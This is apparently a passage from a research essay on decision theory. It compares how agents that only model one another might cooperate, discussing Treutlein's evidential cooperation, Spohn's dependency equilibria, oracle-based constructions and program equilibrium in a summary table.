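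Treutlein uses Spohn's dependency equilibria to decide which compromises are stable, and generalises Spohn's folk theorem about them. Any definite plan that gives every agent at least as much as a Nash equilibrium does is a dependency equilibrium, but if the agents' actions are independent, only Nash equilibria remain. In the proof, each agent believes that if it departed from the plan, the others would play the Nash equilibrium. This belief supports lopsided compromises as well as it supports full cooperation. So the evidential approach also has a selection problem, and the theorem gives no reason to expect distant agents to solve it in the same way.

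Treutlein shows that under the Nash bargaining solution, some of the cooperators can sometimes also do better by leaving the compromise and making a separate arrangement among themselves.

His model assumes that the agents hold the same beliefs about what each type of agent will do. He calls this assumption "too restrictive" unless something like repeated interaction or mutual simulation produces those shared beliefs. He also assumes that agents can commit to the compromise, or never learn enough to want to change it. A causal decision theorist would again object to the commitment, because an agent that has worked out what the others will do can gain by breaking it.

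### What each construction takes for granted

The proposals for cooperation need different things, and most of these are missing when agents only model each other.

| Construction | What the agents know or share | If they only model each other |
|---|---|---|
| best response with a reflective oracle | one accurate oracle | they have no oracle, but defecting in the dilemma doesn't require one |
| NicerBot | one accurate oracle, and which move counts as cooperation | they have no oracle |
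| programs that simulate or search for proofs | each other's source code | their models may differ from the real code |
| matching with a cooperative oracle | one accurate oracle, selected for all of them | they have no oracle, and nobody selects a prediction |
| ruling out outcomes cell by cell | each other's rules, the same grid and common random numbers | they could share these only by luck or through an obvious convention |
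| safe Pareto improvements | commitments that they can verify | they can't verify anything |
| evidential cooperation | a strong link between their choices, and the same compromise | similar agents may have the link, but unusual ones don't |

An agent may not need its opponent's exact source code. The four programs in Oesterheld's note cooperate with one another although they work in different ways, so a model that captures how the opponent responds might be good enough even if it gets the details wrong. An agent that relies on proofs has less room for error, because a proof about the model may not hold for the real opponent.

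Evidential cooperation comes closest to working without contact or an outside device, but it assumes that an agent first forms beliefs about what similar agents will do and then chooses. Treutlein points out that the agent can't fully separate these steps. To form the beliefs, it has to work out how the others reason about it, and committing to respond to them in a certain way could change that reasoning. It therefore has to make some choices while still forming the beliefs those choices depend on. Max Daniel, who commented on a draft of Treutlein's work, linked this problem to his doubts that evidential cooperation has practical implications for humans.
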